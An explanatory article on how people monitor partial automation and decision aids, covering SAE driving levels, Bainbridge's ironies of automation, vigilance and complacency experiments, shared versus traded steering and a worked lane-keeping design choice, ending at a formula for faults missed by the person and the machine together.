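# Human attention and error when people supervise driver assistance and decision aids

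## What a person does when a machine does part of the work

When a machine does part of a job, a person usually has to set its goals, watch it and step in when needed. Engineers call this supervisory control. Pilots do it with an autopilot, and operators do it in the control rooms of power stations. Ordinary drivers now do it too, in cars that steer themselves along a motorway. Researchers in human factors, a field that combines psychology and engineering design, study how this work affects where people look, how far they trust the machine and which mistakes they make.

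### From controlling to watching

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined supervisory control of remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were close to the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do one-off seabed jobs on its own. The compromise was a vehicle with sensors, motors and a computer that could decide and act by itself for short periods under restricted conditions. A person monitored it and occasionally reprogrammed it or took direct control.

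A manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the same years shows how operator and machine divided the work. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut once, recorded the position with a button, and entered a short program telling the arm to grip the nut, turn it half a revolution and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the arm turned it again. The operator could then run the whole sequence with one button, halt it with a stop button, or take over at once by pulling on the control stick. The operator still had plenty to do, but the work now consisted of planning, instructing, monitoring and intervening.

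Monitoring is a different activity from control, even when the person sits in the same seat and looks at the same scene. Someone who steers by hand acts, sees the result and corrects it, many times a minute. A crosswind reaches such a driver through the wheel. A person who only monitors has to pick the same information out of displays or the view ahead, with no action of their own to compare it with, and most of the time nothing calls for a response. (An early experiment by Wickens and Kessel found that people in manual control noticed system failures better than people who were monitoring.)

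The arrangement is common wherever mistakes have serious consequences. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) lists chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail and the monitoring of hospital patients.

### Four kinds of system

How much a person has to watch a machine depends on the kind of machine. A driver doesn't have to watch a crash-avoidance system, such as automatic emergency braking. The system warns the driver, or briefly brakes or steers, in an emergency, and the driver does all the driving before and after.

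A decision aid gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include hospital software that recommends orders to a doctor or matches a patient's details to treatment guidelines. The US Food and Drug Administration covers such software in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the agency's position is that clinicians can come to rely too heavily on the software's recommendations, especially when time is short, and that somebody needs to review the output independently.

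Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Super Cruise, a partial automation system General Motors has sold since 2017, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads as long as they keep their eyes on the road.

The last kind of system takes over control. Nobody in a Waymo driverless taxi does any of the driving, and the company runs these taxis in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Systems that drive without supervision but may need the person to take over again are an awkward case of this kind.

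### The SAE levels, and who watches the road

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for cars. It sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how the person and the system divide the driving. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes this division in its one-page chart, *Levels of Automation*, as "you drive, you monitor" at Levels 0 to 2 and "system drives" from Level 3 up.

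| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | What remains for the person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Driver | All of the driving | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver | The rest of the driving, and supervision | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Driver | Supervision, and immediate correction | Super Cruise |
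| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives, in set conditions | System | Takeover on request, or after an obvious vehicle fault | Mercedes Drive Pilot |
| 4 (driverless system) | Drives, in set conditions, and brings itself to safety | System | Nothing | Waymo taxi |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | System | Nothing | None on sale |

SAE International classifies crash-avoidance systems as Level 0, however advanced they are, because it reserves the term "driving automation" for systems that do part of the driving on a sustained basis. Emergency braking is brief and does not change the driver's role. The SAE scale does not cover decision aids outside the car.

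For attention, the most important difference is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the driver must look for trouble and "constantly supervise these support features", according to SAE's public chart, reprinted in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022). At Level 3 the user need only be what the standard calls receptive. They may ignore the road as long as they will notice a request to take over, just as people can hear a telephone ring without monitoring it. SAE International still expects the user to feel a burst tyre pull the car hard to the left and to act, whether or not the system asks, but it does not expect the same if the glass drops out of a side mirror.

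Three features of the scheme catch people out, and an investigator will meet all of them. A level belongs to a feature while it is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the next street. The manufacturer assigns the level, and the facts that settle it are matters of design and of the instructions to the driver; a test drive will not reveal them. And a role is only an expectation. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged still has the role of driver, on SAE's definition, "even while s/he is neglecting it". The level fixes what the driver ought to be doing. Finding out what drivers in fact do takes observation. (SAE also means its roles technically. Who is liable in law is another matter.)

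In late 2026 almost every private driver who uses automation must still supervise it. NHTSA states that every vehicle on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times. Mercedes-Benz brought a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, to American roads in 2023, but it worked only up to about 40 miles per hour and on certain roads, and the newest S-Class arrived in the US without it, as Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*. The company came to "regret" rushing Level 3, Bierenkoven writes in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, and now offers what it calls "Level 2++". SAE's levels are discrete and include no such level, so a driver who must supervise the system is at Level 2. The Associated Press, in *From 'Hands-Free' to 'Eyes-Off'* (2026), found no passenger car in production that lets its driver look away,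 though General Motors plans one for 2028.

The set conditions in which a Level 4 system can drive itself can shrink as well as grow. Waymo took its cars off all US freeways in November 2026 after several traffic incidents but kept testing there with trained specialists, according to FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London, is the classic explanation of why watching a machine is hard. Bainbridge argued that automation can enlarge the problems with the human operator that it was supposed to remove. The paper is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Strauch (2017), in a tribute with the same title, counted some 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by late 2016.

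The argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. Designers make errors too, so this moves some of the human error to the design stage. More importantly, no designer can automate everything. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, and a disproportionate share of them are hard because the easy ones have been automated.

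When a machine does part of the work, the person still has to monitor it and to take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong. Bainbridge discusses the takeover first. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching may have become a novice again. Such an operator also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction a moment ago. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than average.

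A person monitoring an automated process also lacks knowledge of its current state. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who is monitoring and has to act immediately has had no time to do this, and so decides on minimal information.

Bainbridge thought that operators could not monitor well, based on vigilance studies in which Mackworth found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, which raises the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating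 for it until it is beyond control.

Bainbridge described a more serious irony. The company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it does the job properly. When a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify each step and can judge only whether the outcome looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task to begin with, it is hard to see why it should be trusted to assess the outcome.

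Automation takes the operator out of active control but leaves them a task that only someone in active control could do. As a result, the most reliable systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

Bainbridge's argument may only partly carry over to cars. It rests on examples and other people's experiments, and parts of it are specific to control rooms. A motorway is busier than the displays behind the half-hour figure, so that figure can't be treated as a limit on driving. Her evidence is also mixed. She cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator, which suggests that help is worth most when the workload is high.

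The car is the harder case, though, because a driver at motorway speed often has only a few seconds to respond to a failure. Bainbridge would let a person deal with a failure if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. She held that only a reliable automatic response will do when a failure runs its course in a few seconds without warning. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

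### Monitoring, vigilance, trust and error

People who approve or investigate supervised systems can track these effects through four outcomes. The first is monitoring, meaning how often the person checks the system and where they look. Complacency means checking less often than the system's failure rate and the stakes warrant, so checking rarely is sensible with a dishwasher but complacent on a ship's bridge.

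Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare signals, and the vigilance decrement is its decline over time on watch. Vigilance can fail even when monitoring looks perfect. An operator can look at every dial and fill in the log without taking in the numbers. Similarly, a camera pointed at a driver's eyes can't show whether the driver is taking in what they look at.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Too little trust makes the machine useless. Bainbridge therefore warned against staging artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Too much trust produces automation bias, where a person gives an aid's output more weight than the evidence warrants.

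Finally, people who rely on an aid make two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. On 10 June 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. Its officers believed they were some 17 miles away. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the satellite navigation (GPS) antenna had come loose, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed and ignores drift. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to detect the change. An alarm was set to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 metres. But both were now dead reckoning, so the positions matched and the alarm did not sound as wind and sea pushed the ship off its track. The National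 Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first in its statement of probable cause, and also faulted the cruise line. Nobody was hurt, and the accident cost about $7 million.

A person makes a commission error by following an aid's wrong advice. Early on 4 May 2022, the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* was about to enter a narrow channel through the Great Barrier Reef, and its crew was relying on a faulty GPS unit that showed the ship in the wrong place. The ship came close to Bond Reef before a marine pilot averted a grounding at the last minute. The Maritime Executive's *Overreliance on GPS Nearly Caused Grounding in Great Barrier Reef* (2024) describes the incident, drawing on the Australian investigators' report.

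Errors of omission and commission can be hard to tell apart in a real accident. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers missed a problem but also believed a wrong position, so that accident could count as either. An omission rate is the share of problems the aid failed to flag that the person missed too, and a commission rate is the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that the person followed. Accident files alone are not enough to calculate either rate, because the occasions when somebody caught the mistake seldom leave a record.

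## Deciding how much control to give the machine

Designers determine many of these errors before anyone uses the system, by choosing which parts of the job the machine will do. For example, a driver can't ignore a motor that is turning the steering wheel the way a radiologist can ignore software that only points to a shadow on a scan.

### Stages and levels

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Hospitals use automation at every stage. A bedside monitor alerts the nurse to an abnormal heart rhythm, other software combines the symptoms into a diagnosis or recommends a treatment, and an infusion pump delivers the drug.

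A machine can do none, some or all of each stage, and the level of automation at one stage does little to determine the level at another. For example, a doctor may choose the treatment unaided after a fully automated diagnosis. The levels are easiest to see in the choice of an action, for which Sheridan and Verplank had already written a scale in their work on undersea vehicles. Low on the scale, the computer offers the person several options. Higher up, it picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it. At the top, it decides and acts alone.

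SAE's levels rate automation with a single number for the whole of driving. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator which found that several airlines tried using a similar scale in their cockpits and abandoned it. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management computer in different combinations, which don't fall into a single order.

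A designer or approver can instead list the four stages for each function, mark the level of automation at each, and ask what the person would still be doing if the machine got that stage wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the choice to depend first on the consequences for human performance, including workload, complacency, loss of skill and situation awareness (noticing what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next). They would then consider how reliable the machine is and how serious a wrong action would be.

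### What changes as automation increases

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it worked at a higher level within a stage, extended to a later stage, or both.

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then correlated the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when a measure rises with every step up in automation, −1 when it falls with every step, and 0 when there is no trend. If an experiment compared three degrees of automation and only the highest gave a significantly better result, tau is 0.82.

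| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but just short of statistical significance |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower, and only just significant |

Wickens had named this pattern the lumberjack effect: the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

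The experiments disagreed more than the averages show. Performance after a breakdown got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, and two experiments found that workload rose steeply with automation. The awareness figure is partly a count of mistakes, because the team treated omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness. Tau measures how consistent a trend is, not how large, so nobody can work out from −0.34 how many extra seconds a pilot will need or how many extra crashes to expect.

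The analysis does undermine the advice, common since the 1990s, that a medium degree of automation is best. The team found no degree up to which automation helped in normal operation without making failures more harmful. More automation is worth having when its benefit in normal operation exceeds the chance of a failure multiplied by the extra harm done because the person is less involved. These quantities, and therefore the best degree of automation, differ from task to task.

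### From advice to action

The step from automation that only gathers or analyses information to automation that also chooses the action seemed to matter more than the others. In the six experiments that compared the two, the correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90.

The likely reason is that choosing an action forces people to look at the situation. When software shows an air traffic controller that two aircraft are converging, the controller still has to compare headings and heights to decide which one to turn. If the software also recommends the turn, the controller can accept it without making the comparison, and then knows less about the traffic when the software fails. The generation effect, a related finding from memory research, is that people remember what they have produced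 themselves better than what they were given.

The −0.90 deserves less confidence than its size suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from one Berlin group that included two of the meta-analysis's co-authors. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and the team recommends an easy precaution, which is to give people some part in choosing and carrying out the action if they may have to resume the task by hand. Two experiments are too few to establish the boundary as a law, so designers should test carefully around it.

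### Out of the loop

The best-known experiment on why people recover badly when automation fails is Endsley and Kiris (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that reaches decisions by applying stored rules. They compared five levels of control, in which people decided alone, received recommendations, approved the system's choice, could veto it, or had no part in the decision. Then the system failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

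People with poorer situation awareness were slower to decide after the failure. In Onnasch and colleagues' rankings, automation in this experiment had a correlation of −0.84 with both performance after the failure and situation awareness. Rated workload didn't change with automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people take in less when they watch a decision being made than when they make it themselves.

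This result has not held in every study. In Endsley and Kaber's dynamic control task, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), situation awareness tended to rise with automation (0.60) and workload also rose (0.80), while performance after a failure barely changed (0.03).

"Out of the loop" also covers several problems, which an investigator should separate because they call for different remedies. Slides from NASA's engineering academy distinguish failing to notice that something is wrong, failing to understand what is wrong, and having lost the skill to fix it. Their example of failing to notice is a China Airlines jet that rolled over in flight after the crew had not monitored its engine thrust. People can also misread automation that has not failed. Endsley lists the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, whose crew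 may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A clearer display of the selected mode might have helped them, but better failure detection would not have.

### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off holds there. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. In one of the four, air traffic controllers did no better or worse on any measure as automation increased. In another, airline pilots did better in routine conditions with more automation. In a third, military personnel routing drones did worse with more automation, even when it worked.

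That complaint is fair, but the four experiments are weak evidence against the trade-off too. The remaining one had only three people in each condition. Because the ranking method treats every non-significant difference as a tie, an experiment too small to detect an effect appears in the table as a zero.

Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiments are stronger evidence. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reviews four of them. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the records and found 17 moments when crews had probably fallen out of the loop. After experts examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In another, from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness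 or the handling of failures. The participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and could choose not to use the aid.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the main test of whether more automation brings trade-offs. Eight crews of licensed operators worked through realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with automation, though it had been predicted to fall. The study found no effect on workload or the handling of failures.

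Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is degree of automation), replied that the automation in this experiment never failed. A relief valve in the plant stuck open, but the computerised procedures kept working. An aid that helps a crew manage faults, and keeps working itself, could easily improve their handling of a stuck valve. The awareness test asked operators how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference, and that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. The operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the predicted pattern.

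Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their conclusion. Wickens and colleagues have the stronger argument about the valve, because the experiment can't show how a crew would cope with a procedure system that skipped a step, which is the case a safety assessor would worry about. Every scenario also involved a stuck valve, so the later ones were unlikely to have surprised the crews. Jamieson and Skraaning are right on the wider point. Most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from students who had just learned a laboratory task, so control room designers can't use its numbers.

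Part of the disagreement may depend on what else the person has to do. Automation frees attention, which a crew with a single procedure to follow can give to the plant, whereas a driver may give it to a phone. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of experiments, found that awareness got worse under both kinds of automation when drivers took up other tasks. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that findings on workload in partially automated cars are also mixed, with some studies finding no difference from manual driving.

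There is even less evidence about ordinary users of decision aids. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) notes that generative AI automates all four stages at once for nearly a billion people who have no training in supervising it. It is still unclear whether the trade-off is milder or worse for them.

### Trading control and sharing it

Two systems can automate the same stages and still leave the person with very different work. Under traded control, the person and the machine take turns steering, and the person watches while the machine steers. Under shared control, both steer at once. The driver's hands stay on the wheel while a motor also applies force to it, so the driver can feel which way the machine is steering.

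George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared and traded steering in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. "Meaningful human control" means that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that somebody should be answerable for what it does. Twenty-four drivers steered along a two-way country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic despite oncoming cars. Each made four runs with shared steering and four with traded steering. In the traded mode, the automation gave up control when the driver turned the wheel with more than a small force (0.2 newton metres), and began to take over again once the driver had relaxed for more than a second. On every run, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist.

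Drivers reacted sooner with shared steering, by 1.33 standard deviations. The peak force they needed on the wheel was 0.57 standard deviations lower, and their minimum time to collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer. Driving smoothness and the amount of conflict between driver and motor did not differ.

The difference in time to collision is the smallest of these results but the safest to rely on, because the researchers defined time to collision the same way in both modes. They timed drivers' reactions from a different signal in each mode, so part of the large gap in reaction time may come from the measurement.

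The conditions also encouraged drivers to stay alert. The researchers had warned them that the system might cause collisions, and it failed about once every two minutes. A commuter whose car has steered faultlessly for months has less reason to stay alert. Neither mode was state of the art, and the traded-control mode had no warning sounds.

The drivers felt more in control on runs where they had reacted more slowly, and they felt about equally responsible in both modes. User surveys alone are therefore not enough to justify approving a system, because a driver can sincerely report being in control and responsible and still react too late.

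Shared control can go wrong when the motor pushes too hard. The more the driver and the motor pushed against each other on the wheel, the less drivers felt that the car understood them, and some said control was being taken away from them. George and colleagues advise designers to make intervention effortless, to show what the automation is about to do, and to make clear whether the driver or the automation has authority.

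Survey responses from owners of real cars give some support to the same idea. For *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation. In the cars surveyed, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on when the driver adjusted the car's position within the lane, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car. The Tesla driver then had to switch the system back on, but Super Cruise could resume by itself once the driver returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

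The owners watched videos of a motorway drive, including one in which a pickup with a trailer weaved in and out of the next lane. Owners of the systems that allow shared steering were 48% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free while passing it. They were 40% less likely to say so when the pickup held steady but ran along the lane line. The two groups gave similar answers about staying hands-free on an empty road.

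These are stated intentions, and people who buy a Tesla may differ from people who buy a Nissan. Hands-free driving is less likely to explain the difference between the groups, since each group combined one hands-free system with one that requires hands on the wheel. The most useful finding for a designer may be that owners of all four makes tended to believe their system allowed shared steering. If the design does change behaviour, it seems to do so through habit rather than through drivers' knowledge of how their car works. IIHS researcher Alexandra Mueller suggests that drivers hesitate to steer when they know they will have to reactivate the system afterwards.

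### A worked choice: lane keeping

Suppose a carmaker wants to help drivers stay in lane on motorways and must decide how much control to give the system. The driver will have to supervise the system. The carmaker needs to plan for roadworks where the camera follows an old painted line out of the lane and the system gives no warning.

| Degree | What the machine does | What the driver does | When the camera follows the wrong line |
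|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Finds the lane and judges whether the car is leaving it | Steers | The warning is missing or false, and the car goes where the driver steers it |
| Shared steering | Also chooses a path and pushes gently on the wheel | Steers, with hands on the wheel | The driver feels the pull and holds against it |
| Traded steering | Chooses a path and steers alone until overridden | Watches | The car leaves the lane unless the driver notices and takes over |

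A driver may have very little time to take over when automated steering fails. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.85 metres on each side. If it drifts sideways at half a metre per second, it reaches the line in 1.7 seconds, and at 110 km/h it travels about 50 metres in that time. Drivers who are only watching often need longer than that to take over. Bainbridge thought a person was no safeguard against failures like this, which run their course in seconds.

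A lane-departure warning is the safest choice if the camera is often wrong, because the driver never stops steering, but it helps a tired driver the least. The carmaker could add a brief push on the wheel at the lane edge. Like automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes, this would leave the driver's role unchanged.

Shared steering is the better default when the camera is good and the driver must still supervise. The system acts rather than only advising, but the driver keeps steering too. Only one small simulator study and one survey support choosing it over traded steering, so the carmaker should check the choice with its own drivers. It should stage the wrong-line failure on a test track or in a simulator, after a long stretch of faultless steering and without warning drivers that failures are coming, and measure how close the car gets to the line.

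Traded steering offers the most comfort, and the case for it usually rests on reliability, but a more reliable camera does not always make the car safer. Suppose the camera follows a wrong line once in 500 hours and drivers fail to catch one case in 200. The car then leaves its lane once in 100,000 hours. If an update makes the camera five times as reliable, but drivers, who now hardly ever see a failure, miss one in 40, the car still leaves its lane once in 100,000 hours. A carmaker that picks traded steering therefore has to remeasure how often drivers miss failures each time it improves the camera.

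Whether steering is shared or traded, logs from cars on the road will show some of the problems early. With shared steering, the sign is drivers pushing hard against the motor at the same places. With traded steering, the signs are late, large corrections, or drivers who don't move over within the lane when a lorry comes close to the line.

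## Estimating how often a supervisor will miss a failure

The number of unnoticed failures depends on how often the machine fails and how often the supervisor misses a failure. Engineers can usually estimate the machine's failure rate from test logs. The supervisor's miss rate is harder to estimate because it varies with how long the person has been watching, what else they are doing and how the machine has behaved so far.

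### The clock test

Research on missed signals began because wartime radar operators in British patrol aircraft seemed to miss more submarines the longer they kept watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job and published the results in 1948. A pointer moved round a blank clock face one step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once, and the person watching had to press a key. People watched alone for two hours and caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 75% after that.

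This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge took her half-hour figure from Mackworth, but the decline starts sooner than that figure suggests. *Underload on the Road* (2021) reports that most of it comes in the first 15 minutes and that performance then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. A ten-minute trial of a new system therefore measures its supervisors near their best. Even in the first half-hour, Mackworth's watchers missed about one jump in seven.

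### Misses, false alarms and caution

When people catch fewer signals, they may have become worse at telling a signal from everything else, or they may simply want more evidence before they respond. Signal detection theory calls the first a loss of sensitivity and the second a shift in response bias. To separate them, a researcher needs the hit rate H (the share of real signals the person reports) and the false alarm rate F (the share of harmless events the person reports as signals):

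sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing, and a higher c means they are more cautious about responding. In this invented example, the share of signals missed doubles from 15% to 30% during a watch, for two different reasons.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
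|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Later, if the person has only become more cautious | 70% | 1.5% | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Later, if the person has only become less sensitive | 70% | 13% | 1.7 | 0.3 |

A supervisor who has become too reluctant to intervene may improve after learning that a needless intervention does little harm, but one who can no longer tell failures from normal operation needs a rest or a clearer display. A company that records only misses can't tell which problem it has, so car logs should also record when drivers took over needlessly.

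If failures are very rare, most things that look like a failure are something else, so it is reasonable to wait for stronger evidence before responding. Supervisors of very reliable machines will therefore tend to respond late, however alert they are.

### Why detection falls

Psychologists disagree about the cause of the decrement. The underload explanation is that watchers have so little to do that their attention drifts. The depletion explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the person can restore it. A third explanation, mind-wandering, is similar to underload, except that the cause is the person's own thoughts, which take over once the task has become routine.

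If supervisors miss failures because they are underloaded, giving them more to do should help, but if they miss them because their attention is depleted, giving them less to do should help. One way to test these explanations is to make the watching harder, which should improve performance if people are bored and worsen it if they are exhausted.

In their first experiment, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people watch for hazards that a simulated car's automation could not detect while the car drove itself for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, the share of hazards people caught fell steeply and their responses slowed. They rated the job as demanding and stressful.

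The team then tested 60 drivers at different levels of difficulty. The car followed a straight country road in fog, and another car waited at each junction. Most had stopped safely, but about one in 19 stuck out about 40 centimetres into the driver's lane. When one did, the driver had to press a button on the wheel. Some drivers passed a waiting car every four seconds and others every two. The waiting cars alternated between left and right for some drivers and were on a random side for others.

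Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over the drive, and that even in the first ten minutes the best rate was close to 88%. Drivers caught fewer hazards when the cars came faster and when they could not predict the side, as the depletion account predicts. False alarms also fell during the drive, so the drivers had become more cautious about reporting hazards, but they had lost sensitivity too. The support for depletion is only partial, because the account also predicts a steeper decline in the harder conditions, and the differences in that direction were not statistically significant.

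Both accounts may be right. Mishler and Chen (2023), in *Boring but demanding*, found signs of depletion and of disengagement in the same simulated drives. Occasional breaks for a task unrelated to driving reduced the vigilance decrement more than breaks for a driving-related task did. Such breaks are hard to recommend for partial automation, because drivers are supposed to keep their eyes on the road the whole time.

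These percentages may not fully carry over to a real car, because the task was more like Mackworth's clock test than motorway driving. Each waiting car in the fog was visible for about a third of a second, and one arrived at least every four seconds. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed driving experiments on vigilance and found little overlap between their tasks and the classic tasks that showed the vigilance decrement. They also found major differences between the simulator and on-road studies.

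The direction of the effect is better established than its size. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) state their finding in the title of their paper, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. *Mind the road* (2025), a simulator study, found a weaker version of the same pattern. Responses slowed slightly over time under partial automation and stayed about level in manual driving, though neither time nor automation had a significant effect by itself.

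### The complacency experiments

Mackworth's watchers had only one task, but a pilot or control-room operator has several and can neglect the automated one without feeling idle. The classic experiment on this is in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), a report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes the set-up in more detail.

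Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges. Software did most of the gauge monitoring. A needle shifted away from its normal position sixteen times every ten minutes. Usually a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, it gave no warning and the green "OK" light stayed on. The person then had ten seconds to notice the needle and press a key.

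For half the people, the software caught faults at a constant rate, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For the other half, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Everyone did four half-hour sessions. The researchers told them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed, but also that they should concentrate on the other two tasks.

People with the inconsistent software caught 82% of its failures, compared with 33% for people with the consistent software. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every ten-minute block after that. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the software off, so people had to respond to every fault themselves. The consistent group improved but never caught up with the other group. In a second experiment, people who had only the gauges to monitor caught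 nearly every failure, and the consistency of the software made no difference.

So the low figure came from steady automation combined with competing work. High reliability doesn't seem to have caused it, because people whose software caught 9 of 16 faults did no better than those whose software caught 14. But each of those subgroups had only six people, and a 1993 experiment by May and colleagues found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. Even then, they did worse than people working by hand.

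An earlier experiment for the US aviation regulator had looked for the same effect and not found it. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours and spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half had an aid that pointed out such pairs but missed two, one early and one near the end. The aided students caught those two pairs 35 times out of a possible 40, and the unaided students caught them 36 times out of 40.

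The obvious way to reconcile these findings is that these students had little to do except watch the screen. They also took the job seriously, and the researchers had told them that backing up the aid was an important part of it. But the two totals make the result look more reassuring than it is. With 40 chances in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points. Each pair also stayed at the same altitude for 90 seconds, so a slow response still counted as a catch. At the first failure, the aided students took 28 seconds on average, against 14 for the others, though the gap had nearly closed by the second failure. The aid would have looked much worse if the students had had only 20 seconds to act.

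### What the person and the machine miss together

A fault gets through only if the machine misses it and the person then misses it too:

share of faults missed by the team = (1 − reliability) × (1 − human detection rate)

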